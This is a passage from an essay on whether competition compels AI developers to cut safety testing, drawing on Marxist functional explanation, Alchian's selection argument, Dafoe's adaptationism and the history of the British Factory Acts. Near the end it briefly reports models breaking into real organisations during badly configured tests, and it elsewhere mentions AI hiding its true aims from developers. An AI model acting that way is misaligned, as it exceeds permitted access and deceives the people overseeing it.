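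Kulveit and colleagues could reply that keeping a person involved will become a greater disadvantage as AI improves. If an employee takes an hour to check a decision, the delay is a small burden when the decision takes a week, but may be intolerable when it takes a second. This is already true of high-speed share trading, where no one could approve each order. The reply is a good one for work in which speed decides who wins. An hour of checking matters far less for a mortgage, which takes weeks to arrange anyway, partly because the buyer has to find a house. The prediction is therefore well supported for some decisions and barely supported for others, and the overall result depends on how many decisions are of each kind.

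### States that need their citizens' labour

Drago, the critic of the Mechanize essay, and Rudolf Laine make a more specific argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often have worse governments. A ruler who lives on oil money does not need educated, healthy taxpayers and can neglect schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine fear that AI able to do most jobs would have the same effect everywhere, because governments and companies that could get their income from machines would lose their reason to invest in people. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains a similar argument about the state.

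One explanation is that states serve their citizens because they depend on citizens' labour. It mostly fails Elster's third and fourth conditions, since governments know that healthy workers pay more tax. It can still be a good explanation, but its mechanism is foresight, helped by citizens' power to refuse to work, pay or fight. In Roemer's collection, Elster discussed why a state that depends on business for its taxes looks after business. He compared the state to a farmer who keeps a goose alive because it lays golden eggs, and added that this doesn't make the goose the farmer's master. Workers whose taxes support the state may be in much the same position as the goose, and would have reason to worry if the state found a cheaper source of revenue.

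Drago and Laine's account does not fully explain why needing people's labour would lead to treating them well. Slave owners in the American South depended on the labour of enslaved people and used violence to get it. A table in Cohen's essay for Roemer helps to explain the difference. Slaves have no control over their own capacity to work, serfs have some, and wage workers have full control. A state or an employer has to bargain with people who can withdraw their labour, though those people must still overcome the temptation to leave striking to others. The argument should therefore be about the power to refuse work, which workers can lose without any automation, for example when a government bans strikes. They could also lose it before AI was able to do most jobs, if a believable threat of replacement were enough to stop them refusing.

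Labour also cannot be the only mechanism. Democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who have stopped working but vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine could answer that old people's votes count only because an earlier working population was strong enough to win and defend the right to vote. Even if democracy began that way, labour may not be what maintains it now. Cohen allowed that a ruling class can keep its favoured relations after they stop being useful, and voters might likewise keep the institutions that serve them after the state stops needing their work. They would have to do so without the threat of strikes, and nobody knows how much difference that would make.

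Oil states give only partial support. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that rising income from oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the profits from foreign oil companies. If they are right, the danger is greatest when the money goes directly to the rulers. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, kept taxing its people and put much of the oil income into a public fund. It is only one country, but it shows that a government with a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour can still serve them.

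AI also differs from oil in a way that makes Drago and Laine's fear more reasonable. Oil pays for police and soldiers but cannot do their jobs, so even an oil-rich ruler needs some citizens to obey orders. AI might eventually do those jobs, and rulers would then no longer depend on people who can refuse an order. No oil state has yet lost that check, and no historical cases support the argument that AI could remove it.

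### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

Some critics of the AI industry explain the race argument by its benefits to AI companies. They say people keep calling advanced AI inevitable because the idea makes regulation look pointless and encourages investors to buy in early. The critics may be right about these benefits. But if they stop there, they have only found a benefit of the belief, as Merton did with the rain dance, and have not shown how that benefit keeps people believing it.

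Elster borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel between gaining from other people's quarrel and causing it. The police may benefit when two gangs fight, but showing that they started the fight takes a different kind of evidence. Similarly, AI companies could profit from a belief that they did nothing to spread. The belief is older than the companies that now benefit from it, since Vinge was predicting a technological singularity in 1983. A third factor could also explain both the belief and the benefit, as inequality did in Veyne's example. Rapid progress in AI makes its future look inevitable and also makes AI companies valuable, so the belief and the companies' value would rise together even if neither caused the other.

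Cohen's list suggests mechanisms that critics could offer. The simplest is foresight. Companies may repeat the claim because they know it helps them. The recruiting appeal at the end of the Mechanize essay is fairly direct evidence that the idea has a commercial use. It doesn't show that the founders argued for inevitability to recruit people, because sincere believers might end an essay the same way. Self-deception is also possible, because a founder who has staked a career on AI has a motive not to examine the claim closely.

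Selection could also work without any dishonesty. People who think AI is inevitable may be more likely to join AI companies, and investors may be more willing to fund founders who sound certain. Journalists then interview the people who run large companies, so the public hears mostly from believers. Cohen discussed a similar complaint that American newspapers give left-wing commentators little space because this serves the ruling class. He thought Marxists too often made such claims without explaining how the result came about, which invited the reply that they were imagining a conspiracy. He also warned them not to fear that reply too much, because powerful people do meet and agree on what suits them.

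Each of these mechanisms would leave different evidence. Deliberate promotion should appear in a company's internal messages or public relations budget. If investors select for certainty, founders who express doubts should find it harder to raise money than equally able founders who don't. Critics would also have to explain why some people call the race unstoppable but gain nothing from saying so. Many of these people expect the race to end in disaster, and their warnings give governments a reason to impose rules that AI companies may not want. If talk of inevitability is just as common among them, its benefits to the companies cannot be the main reason it persists.

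## Elimination of those who hold back

Elster distrusted most functional explanations but accepted selection as a mechanism where firms compete in a market. For selection to work, firms must differ in some trait, such as how thoroughly they test what they sell. The trait must affect how fast a firm grows or how likely it is to survive, and firms must keep it long enough for the effect to add up. The versions of the trait that help firms grow or survive then become more common without anyone intending it.

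Suppose fifty firms test thoroughly and fifty don't, and that each year one in five of the careful firms closes but only one in ten of the careless ones. After five years, about 16 careful firms and 30 careless ones remain. Selection alone has raised the careless share from half to nearly two thirds, without any firm changing how it tests. Marx's external compulsion, by contrast, works by changing what owners do.

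### Profit without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used selection to replace the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. When managers cannot foresee the future, each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of heavy loss, so maximising profit has no definite meaning. Alchian argued instead that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

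He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, even though none of the drivers know. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed course.

Survival in this account depends on a firm's position relative to its actual competitors. Alchian compared it to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. So if every AI developer tested for a year, selection would not remove any of them for testing. It could work against caution only once some developer tested less. Alchian also made one of the stronger points in economics for the race argument. He thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky"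 people rather than careful ones who gather facts.

But luck also makes success hard to interpret. Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, by Alchian's account, a hundred or so pairs are still playing (an exact calculation gives about eighty). The players still ahead got there by luck alone. An AI company that has led for three years may likewise owe little of its lead to how it treats safety.

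According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's idea, evolutionary economists praise his article as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of profit maximisation. On the mainstream reading, surviving firms behave as if they had maximised profit, so economists can go on assuming that firms maximise profit.

In the 1960s the economist Sidney Winter doubted that selection was so powerful. A successful way of doing business can spread only if the firms using it keep doing so and other firms can learn it. A profitable firm that acts at random has nothing to repeat or teach. The example of the travellers from Chicago avoids this difficulty because each stays on one road. If they all picked a new road every morning, yesterday's lucky drivers would be no more likely than anyone else to find petrol today. Winter added that selection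 is weak where competition is weak, because firms can then survive despite expensive habits.

Alchian used pure chance only to show how little foresight his argument required, and he then added imitation and trial and error. But Winter's point still matters for AI, because a company's testing policy can change with a new chief executive or a bad quarter, and selection cannot build up an effect from a trait that firms keep changing. In 1982 Winter and Richard Nelson proposed that the lasting trait of a firm is its routines, the settled procedures it follows in its work. The case for selection among AI companies depends on whether their testing routines more often last for years or are dropped by the next product launch.

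### Societies that lose to their neighbours

G. A. Cohen never explained well how the usefulness of relations of production brings them about. In 1990 the philosopher Christopher Bertram proposed that selection among societies was the missing mechanism. A society whose economic relations hold back its productive forces will have some rivals with better tools and weapons. These rivals may conquer it, dominate its trade, or frighten its rulers into reform. Societies with more advanced technology therefore survive geopolitical competition more often, and relations that promote productive growth become more common.

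Selection helps with two objections to Cohen. The first is that the class that wants new relations of production may be weak. This matters less when a country has rivals at its border, because the old rulers may make the change themselves, as Russia's did when they freed the serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War. The second is that economies grew slowly for long periods, as Brenner described. Selection can allow for this because a single breakthrough is enough. Once England had grown rich and could arm itself accordingly, other countries had to respond, however long they had stagnated.

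But the qualities that win wars are not always the ones that make a society productive. The Mongols conquered Song China in the thirteenth century, although China was far richer and had gunpowder. Prussia in 1740 had one of the largest armies in Europe, though about a dozen countries had more people, because its kings spent most of their revenue on soldiers. A few such cases don't refute Bertram's claim, which is about what happens more often, and the Mongols did keep Chinese farming going after they won. But they show that selection might favour states that take a lot from their people over states that produce a lot.

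Bertram's repair also changes the theory by attributing much of the pressure to rivalry between states, whereas Marx explained history mainly by the relationship between people and their productive forces.

### Military-economic adaptationism

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe used an argument from selection to defend technological determinism, which critics often call a view that nobody holds. According to his theory, military-economic adaptationism, people can organise their technology and their lives in many ways, but military and economic competition eliminates the arrangements that leave a society too poor or too weak, and so pushes societies along similar paths.

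Dafoe limited the theory to large scales. Historians who study how engineers and officials made particular decisions find dead ends, rival designs and accidents. Scholars who compare civilisations over centuries find that later ones mostly use more energy, travel faster and build higher. Dafoe argued that both groups can be right, because technology tends to converge over long periods and among many competing societies, even though the same history looks contingent when studied in detail.

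In February 2025 Dafoe explained the theory to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. He compared his critics to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones, and who wrongly dismiss someone who has noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead but cannot say how the moon moves it. This resembles Cohen's argument that a person can know why something happens before knowing how. The argument is less convincing for history than for tides, because tides can be observed repeatedly and there has been only one industrial revolution for everyone else to react to. Dafoe accepted that the lack of a mechanism was a challenge, so he proposed competition as a mechanism.

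In Dafoe's account, selection works at several levels. Two people can invent a new kind of art as they please, but to spread it everywhere they need money and must avoid too much opposition. A way of life that spreads further has to compete economically, and for most of history it eventually had to compete militarily too. The highest level is the natural environment, which can destroy a civilisation that beats all its neighbours. An opponent of determinism had written that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

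### Japan and the steamships

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunmakers under central control and paid them not to make guns, and according to Dafoe the country forgot how to make them. Samurai kept their place at the top of society for two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind and cannon that could shell the shore. He said he would return the next year with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen and a new government was studying everything it could about Western industry.

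Japan never gave up guns completely. Farmers kept many to protect their crops, and some samurai went on training with them. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons, and a threat from outside plainly ended its turn away from guns. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that Japan could hold out so long only because it was an island. On the open steppe, its neighbours would have punished the same choice much sooner.

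Nobody eliminated Japan, however. Its rulers saw what had happened to China and changed course before anyone invaded. Dafoe calls this kind of anticipation "vicarious selection." Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel so that failures happen there instead of in flight. In the same way, a government or company can imagine its own defeat and adapt before it happens. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly argues that countries mostly use technology invented abroad, and that their leaders do more to speed its adoption when competition makes them fear attack or coercion.

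Vicarious selection makes the theory apply much more widely but also makes it harder to test. If everyone adapts in advance, an observer sees few wars and few bankruptcies. Dafoe conceded to 80,000 Hours that one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness was driving the behaviour. The two explanations differ when the feared defeat would not have come. A wind tunnel is useful because the air in it behaves like the air outside. An executive's picture of what happens to companies that delay a release may not match the market in this way, in which case the company has cut its tests because of a mistaken belief.

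His other example raises a similar question about which pressure was at work. Britain used to have many small local power systems, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought suited its ideas of local democracy. Dafoe said they lasted until the Second World War, when their cost became excessive and Britain moved to a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament had already set up the body that built the grid. High costs were the argument for it in peacetime, so the example supports the economic half of the theory better than the military half. Britain was also free to keep its local systems for decades before deciding they cost too much.

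### What Dafoe concluded about AI

Dafoe later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and then moved to Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race. In 2024 he published a paper with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel on how competitive pressure and technology affect the internal structure of states. By the time of the interview he was Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance.

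Dafoe qualified the thesis when he applied it to AI, rather than simply predicting that the reckless will win. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times and that the world shares much more common culture, which may weaken selection among states. He thought competition still mattered, because politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that a rival is gaining. He also said that market pressure pushes companies towards some kinds of safety, since an AI assistant that ignores instructions or insults its users is a bad product. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped to develop the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Dafoe guessed that without them the market might have produced it about two years later.

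Customers reward only the care they can notice, so Dafoe suggested that safety researchers look for problems the market will not solve in time, such as a system that hides its true aims from its developer.

He was doubtful about steering technology in general. Choosing a better path requires finding two practicable ones and predicting where each leads. Knowing even one practicable next step is valuable enough to build a business on, so others are probably already taking it. Yet he still called work on safety a very good bet, and he explained his move to Google DeepMind partly by saying that at pivotal moments in history a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people. That is consistent with his theory, which leaves room for individual influence when events are viewed up close. It also means that, although he made the best-known selection argument for technological determinism,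 he did not think selection had settled how AI companies would behave in the next few years.

### How long selection takes

A simple calculation gives a rough length of time for "close range". Suppose a careful firm and a reckless firm start with half the market each, and the reckless one grows by 10 percent a year relative to the other. After *t* years it is 1.1 to the power *t* times as large. To hold 90 percent of the market it must be nine times as large, which takes about 23 years. If it doubles every year relative to the careful firm, it takes just over three years.

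| Years | Reckless firm's share if it gains 10% a year | Reckless firm's share if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 89% |
| 5 | 62% | 97% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 23 | 90% | almost 100% |

Whether skipping tests brings a large and lasting advantage depends on what the tests delay. If the market triples every year and the careful company always releases its models two months later than its rival, it stays at about five sixths of its rival's size, with about 45 percent of the market. But if testing one model also holds up work on the next, so that the company falls a further two months behind each year, its rival gains about 20 percent a year on it and reaches 90 percent of the market after twelve years. A company that can test one model while it builds the next is therefore in a much safer position than one that has to stop.

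Advocates of the race argument can reply that AI markets move faster than this. Better models may attract more users, whose money and data help improve the models further, and a small lead could then double every year. Some expect AI to have the same effect by speeding up AI research. If they are right, selection could eliminate careful companies within a few years. But they need to show that the lead compounds, and examples of companies that released early and did well are not evidence of that.

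If the reckless firm also has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that closes it, then in the slow case it has only about a 31 percent chance of lasting the 23 years it needs to reach a 90 percent share. In the fast case it has about an 85 percent chance of reaching that share, because it is exposed to the risk for less time.

The number of firms also matters. If the slow case began with a hundred careful firms and a hundred reckless ones, about 31 of the reckless firms would remain after 23 years. Each would be nine times the size of a careful firm, and together they would hold nearly three quarters of the market. With only one firm of each kind and the same growth rates and risks, the reckless firm would most likely have closed, leaving the careful one with the whole market. Selection gives reliable results in large populations, but a single accident can reverse them in a small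 one. Even in the large population, a yearly risk of closure above about 9 percent would outweigh the 10 percent growth advantage.

### A handful of AI companies

The AI industry resembles a small population because it has only a few leading companies. If one of them failed, the cause might be its caution, its accounting or a quarrel among its founders, and there would be too few companies to average these factors out.

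AI developers also rarely go out of business the way Alchian's firms do. In 2024 investors put a billion dollars into Safe Superintelligence, a new company that said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. This shows that a developer with no sales can find money, though not that the company is careful. States rescue companies too. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, a chip maker that had fallen behind its rivals, partly because the government wanted advanced chips made at home. A government that sees an AI developer the same way may not let it fail. Such help can save a careful company that has fallen behind, but also a reckless one that has had an accident.

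When an AI company does shrink, its people go elsewhere and take their habits with them, so a model of selection that counts only closures is incomplete. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and put one of Inflection's founders in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. A company that loses its cautious people may even help create a cautious competitor, as OpenAI did with Anthropic.

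Conditions also change quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price, and companies that had competed mainly on quality suddenly had to think about cost. In Alchian's analogy, the petrol had moved to another road. If what customers want changes every year or two, an advantage of 10 percent a year never has the two decades it needs. Such changes could help or hurt safety, since a public scandal could suddenly make trust valuable and a price war could make safety tests seem dispensable.

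Self-driving cars are the closest example of an industry where accidents hurt companies that took risks. In 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit two years later. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Waymo had expanded more slowly, and its faster rivals did not drive it out of business. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Alphabet, which owns Waymo and Google, could afford years of losses, and General Motors also blamed the cost of competing for its decision.

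Accidents may favour caution less reliably in general-purpose AI, because they can be harder to trace. A car company can hardly deny that its car hit someone, but if criminals use a chatbot's advice in an attack, investigators may never learn which chatbot it was. Companies can also survive when they are known to be at fault, as Boeing did after its two crashes, when airlines had only one other large supplier. A large enough disaster would give careful companies no advantage, since it would ruin them along with the company that caused it. Accidents are therefore most likely to favour caution when they are small, visible and easy to trace, and they do least to protect against the dangers that worry people most.

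### The limits of Darwinian explanation

Many of these difficulties are instances of a general problem with Darwinian social science. Bagg (2017), in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, grants that natural selection applies to human practices, the claim his fellow political scientists most often resist. He even assumes, for the sake of argument, that every practice worth studying is an adaptation. But he argues that these assumptions seldom help to explain a particular practice.

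Biologists can usually look for a few constant selection pressures, since an animal must eat, avoid predators and mate, but social practices face many more. Some people may move to the United States because they like capitalism, and others may join Islamic State because they hate it, and a Darwinian can describe both as selection. Researchers can seldom run experiments to find out which pressure matters, because they may not assign religions or social norms to people at random. Observers of AI companies can also explain opposite outcomes by selection. If a careful company prospers, they can say that the market selects for trust, and if a careless one prospers, that it selects for speed. Neither explanation is a discovery unless they committed to it beforehand.

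The Darwinian account may also repeat what everybody already knew. In Bagg's example, an efficient machine spreads through an industry because owners know that it saves money, so calling it an adaptation adds nothing. Similarly, if an AI company's managers say openly that they shortened their tests to keep up with a rival, their decision needs no evolutionary explanation. An observer learns something new from selection only where a firm succeeds for reasons that nobody in it has understood. For example, a company might prosper because its safety team is too small to object, while its managers attribute the success to their own skill.

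Bagg does find the approach useful for judging what was inevitable. Columbus did not have to be the first European to reach the Americas in that period, and Europeans did not have to be the first to build the ships and states that conquered other continents. Ming China gave up its great ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, and others could have made similar choices. But if advanced weapons and hierarchical states helped societies win wars, somebody would eventually have used them, and others would have had to copy them or lose. He adds that a practice can spread this way without benefiting anyone.

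That argument is about what happens "eventually", and Bagg's examples took centuries. At 10 percent a year, the reckless firm has 52 percent of the market after one year, a difference that a single large contract could hide. A determinist may be right that careless developers will hold most of the market in 2050 if conditions stay as they are, without knowing which company will cut its tests next spring. Executives who say that the market would have destroyed their company if it had waited another month need different evidence, such as how much cash the company had left and which customers were about to leave.

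## Whether laws and agreements can change the incentives

Critics of determinism often say that it neglects agency, people's capacity to act otherwise and so change the outcome. A determinist can reply that executives do make decisions, but competition makes them decide the same way. To answer this, critics need to show that people acting together can change what a careless competitor stands to gain, not only that somebody made a choice. Marxists debated whether their own theory allowed for such change, and Parliament attempted it in the nineteenth century with laws on British factories.

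### What Marx meant by "determine"

In *Marx and the Machine*, MacKenzie (1984) doubted that Marx was a strong technological determinist. Marx's sentence linking the hand-mill to feudal society is also poor history. The French historian Marc Bloch found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect more dues when peasants had to use the lords' water-mills.

Marx's 1859 preface sounds like technological determinism if "forces of production" means machines. But he included labour power, and he thought human work was distinctive because it was conscious. He wrote that a bee's honeycomb would shame many architects, but that even the worst architect has the building in his mind before he starts. MacKenzie concluded that people make history at least as much as machines do. This doesn't fully answer a determinist, because a conscious person may still have only one option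 that allows him to survive.

MacKenzie also took up the Welsh critic Raymond Williams's point that "determine" can mean imposing a result, as when a court determines a dispute, or setting a limit, as when lawyers speak of the determination of a lease. If Marx meant that economic structure sets limits, people can act within them and push against them. That reading fits his remark that people make their own history, but in circumstances they inherit rather than choose. It makes Marx easier to defend but leaves open how wide the limits are. Few people would deny that competition limits what an AI company can do, but there is disagreement about whether thorough testing falls within those limits.

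MacKenzie's strongest evidence is the order in which *Capital* describes the rise of machinery. Marx begins with a change in who worked for whom. Merchants employed impoverished spinners and weavers, who kept using the same wheels and looms, often at home, but now worked on materials the merchant owned. Employers later gathered workers under one roof and divided the work so finely that a wire might pass through 92 pairs of hands before it became a needle. Machines came next, partly because skilled workers could still resist their employers.

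Marx thought that the inventions made since 1830 solely to give owners weapons against workers' revolts could fill a whole history. MacKenzie found some support for this in later research. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost than his skilled moulders had. He abandoned them after three years, by which time he had destroyed the moulders' union. MacKenzie warned that inventors' own accounts are unreliable and that historians had studied too few inventions closely to generalise. But if owners can choose machines to win a dispute with their workers, a law that changes the terms of the dispute can change which machines they choose.

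The historian E. P. Thompson defended human agency in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978), an attack on the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser. Althusser called history a process without a subject and treated people as bearers of positions in a structure. He gave politics and ideas an influence of their own, so he was not a simple economic determinist, but Thompson thought his theory left no room for experience, through which people come to understand their position and decide what to do about it. Thompson had argued in 1963 that the English working class helped to make itself through its own societies, newspapers and campaigns. The historian Perry Anderson replied in 1980 that Thompson used "agency" for very different kinds of action. A person who changes jobs and a person who joins a movement to change the rules of employment both act, but only the movement can alter the structure, and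 historians must find out how often such movements succeed. Likewise, an AI executive's power to choose a release date is weak evidence that the executive can change the race.

### The potters' petition

In 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. They said they deplored the harm done by long hours but could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx quoted them in a footnote to his claim that competition compels every owner.

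A shared promise might have been enough if each firm had been willing to cut hours once it knew the others would, as in an assurance game. The potters evidently expected firms to break such a promise. They had a motive to blame their competitors, because they were still employing the children and may have wanted to look humane. But they asked for a law that would bind them too, which is better evidence than an expression of regret.

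In a later edition Marx added a case in which owners did reach an agreement. When the price of cotton rose, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to work shorter hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. So an agreement can hurt its weaker members even if nobody breaks it, because it may let the strongest firms gain on the rest.

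### How the Factory Acts were won

Parliament passed five factory laws between 1802 and 1833 and, by Marx's account, voted no money to enforce them. Under the 1802 Act, magistrates were supposed to appoint visitors to inspect the mills. *Origins of the Factory Acts* reports that magistrates appointed fewer visitors over time, the remaining visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few who still registered. The law worked much like a voluntary agreement that only conscientious owners kept.

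*The Ten Hour Movement and the 1833 Factory Act* (2011) describes the early factory laws as largely the work of benevolent individuals, though Peel also had the support of Lancashire cotton spinners. After 1830 a broader movement campaigned for a ten-hour day. In August 1832 a parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler reported extremely poor conditions in the mills. Sadler lost his seat that December, and Lord Ashley took over his bill. According to the Peel Web, a history site, campaigners hoped that limiting children's hours would also shorten adults' hours, since mills needed both children and adults to run. Opponents secured a Royal Commission, and the government passed a milder law of its own.

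The Factory Act of 1833 banned most work in textile mills by children under nine, and limited those under 13 to eight hours a day and those under 18 to twelve. Its main innovation was a staff of four paid inspectors. According to the UK Parliament website, there were 4,000 mills and owners widely evaded the Act. The Peel Web traces the idea of inspectors to manufacturers who gave evidence to the commission that preceded the Act.

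Owners soon found a gap in the law. They could start and stop each child's hours at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night, so they moved children in and out of the mill until no inspector could work out how long any of them had worked. Owners who had obeyed the Act complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it. An Act of 1844 tried to close the gap by counting every child's hours from when the first child started in the morning, as shown by a public clock such as the one at the nearest railway station. It also extended the twelve-hour limit to women.

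These complaints suggest that regulation can create support for itself. An owner who has already paid to comply gains whenever inspectors catch a rival who hasn't, so he has a reason to ask for stricter enforcement. Elster argued that functional explanations need a feedback mechanism of this kind, and the petitions to Parliament are evidence for this one.

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 was also partly the result of a quarrel between wealthy manufacturers and landowners. The manufacturers wanted to abolish the Corn Laws, which protected landowners' rents by keeping grain expensive, and had promised workers a ten-hour day in return for their help. After Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, landowning Tories retaliated by supporting the ten-hour bill.

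Many mill owners then defied the law. A Stockport cotton spinner named Eskrigge asked an inspector to approve a new scheme of shifting hours, and the inspector refused. Some months later another spinner was charged with using an identical scheme. Eskrigge headed the four magistrates who heard the case, three of them cotton spinners, and they acquitted the man. Eskrigge then introduced the scheme in his own mill. In Lancashire the inspector Leonard Horner brought ten prosecutions, and magistrates supported him in one. In February 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the 1844 Act made its rule on hours unenforceable.

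Workers held angry meetings across Lancashire and Yorkshire, and inspectors warned the government that hostility between the classes had become dangerous. That August Parliament set a working day of ten and a half hours for women and young people, between six in the morning and six in the evening, which left no room for shifting hours. It set a similar limit for children in 1853, half a century after the first Act. Marx concluded that a worker on his own could not resist his employer, and that only a long struggle between classes had produced the normal working day. That struggle was an example of agency in Anderson's stronger sense.

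### Who gained from the 1833 Act

The American economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large textile manufacturers wanted the 1833 Factory Act because it would raise their smaller competitors' costs. Large mills mostly ran on steam. Many small ones ran on water power, employed more children, and worked long hours to make up time lost to droughts and floods. The Reform Act of 1832 had just increased manufacturers' influence in Parliament. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), which summarises Marvel's argument, adds that the same Parliament passed a harsh Poor Law in 1834, so sudden compassion is a poor explanation for the Factory Act.

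A firm can gain from a law that raises its own costs. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) roughly estimates that children were 14 percent of workers in steam-powered mills and 21 percent in water-powered ones. Suppose the law costs a mill an extra two shillings a week for each child (the money figures here are invented). A steam mill with 100 workers pays 28 shillings more, and a water mill of the same size pays 42. If some mills then produce less, and the price of yarn rises enough to bring each of these two mills another 35 shillings, the steam mill is seven shillings better off and the water mill seven shillings worse off. The true difference in the share of children was probably larger, because the estimate uses the low end of the evidence on water mills.

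Marvel's other evidence is that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately often. He was unsure whether this was because large mills had political influence or because small mills broke the law more. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, supports the second explanation, describing the little mills and the water-mills as the worst "in every respect" and saying that they were already dying out. Jane Takes On History expresses doubt that Marvel definitively proves his case.

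Marx's account raises another difficulty for Marvel. Marx describes manufacturers campaigning noisily after 1833 to weaken the Act, until in 1835 the government proposed lowering the age up to which the Act protected children from 13 to 12. The House of Commons refused. It would be strange for an industry to campaign against a law it had written for its own benefit. But Marx writes of manufacturers as a single group and does not record which of them campaigned, so a large mill could have wanted the Act while hundreds of small ones fought it.

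Marvel's argument complicates the story of reform but does not refute it. The campaigners, the workers and some large owners could all have wanted a law in 1833, for different reasons. If Marvel is right, competition gave the large owners a reason to support regulation, a possibility that determinists seldom consider. The law also shortened the working day for some children, whatever the owners' motives.

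### What happened to the mills

Opponents of the Factory Acts predicted ruin. Silk manufacturers said that a limit on children's hours would "stop their works", and won exemptions that lasted for years. Marx reports that a later investigation found their excuse, a shortage of older children, to be a deliberate lie. Bernice Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, judges that the inspectors made regulation a success without ruining the British economy. Textile production grew strongly between 1853 and 1860, and owners who had fought the law pointed proudly to the contrast between their own industry and the unregulated ones. Growing demand for cloth explains some of that success, but the law did not prevent it.

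Marx argued that owners also adapted their machines, running their steam engines faster and at higher pressure once they could no longer lengthen the working day. According to MacKenzie, later research by the economic historian G. N. von Tunzelmann largely confirmed this, though the Ten Hours Act may not have been the only cause. Workers had a shorter day but had to work harder during it. The legal limit matters for the race argument because it redirected technical change without stopping it.

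Even Wedgwood thought it could not cut hours alone, which supports the claim that competition compels a single firm. But the history of the Acts refutes that claim for a whole industry. Parliament brought the potteries under the law soon after the petition, and the firms kept competing on designs, prices and machinery under a limit they had been unable to impose on themselves.

Heilbroner similarly concluded in his 1967 essay that technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". Markets and science had released new technology, but the means of controlling or guiding it were "still rudimentary", so people experienced technical change as an impersonal force. He expected the problem to remain until the public had far more control over technology.

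On this view, determinism can be roughly true at one time and false at another. The Factory Acts fit this view, since competition largely determined children's hours in 1802 and did so much less in 1860. But Heilbroner did not explain who would create the missing controls. The factory workers had to organise for decades and also needed allies. Domestic controls also don't end competition between governments. Heilbroner thought that technology would have the same force under a socialism that aimed at maximum production, and a state that fears its rivals is likely to have that aim.

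### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development of its models if its safeguards were inadequate, but a rewritten policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is among the year's best evidence that competition compels AI companies, because a company whose founders cared about safety made its restraint depend on its rivals.

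Still, Anthropic was not facing bankruptcy like the owner in Marx's example. Clubic's *It surprised us* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. Keeping its promise would have risked its place among the leading developers, and it judged that place more valuable. Its new condition would also be useless as a general rule. If every company paused only when it was well ahead, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

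Anthropic did hold back some work later in the year. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its old promise no longer bound it, so this is better described as a choice, though embarrassment made it easier.

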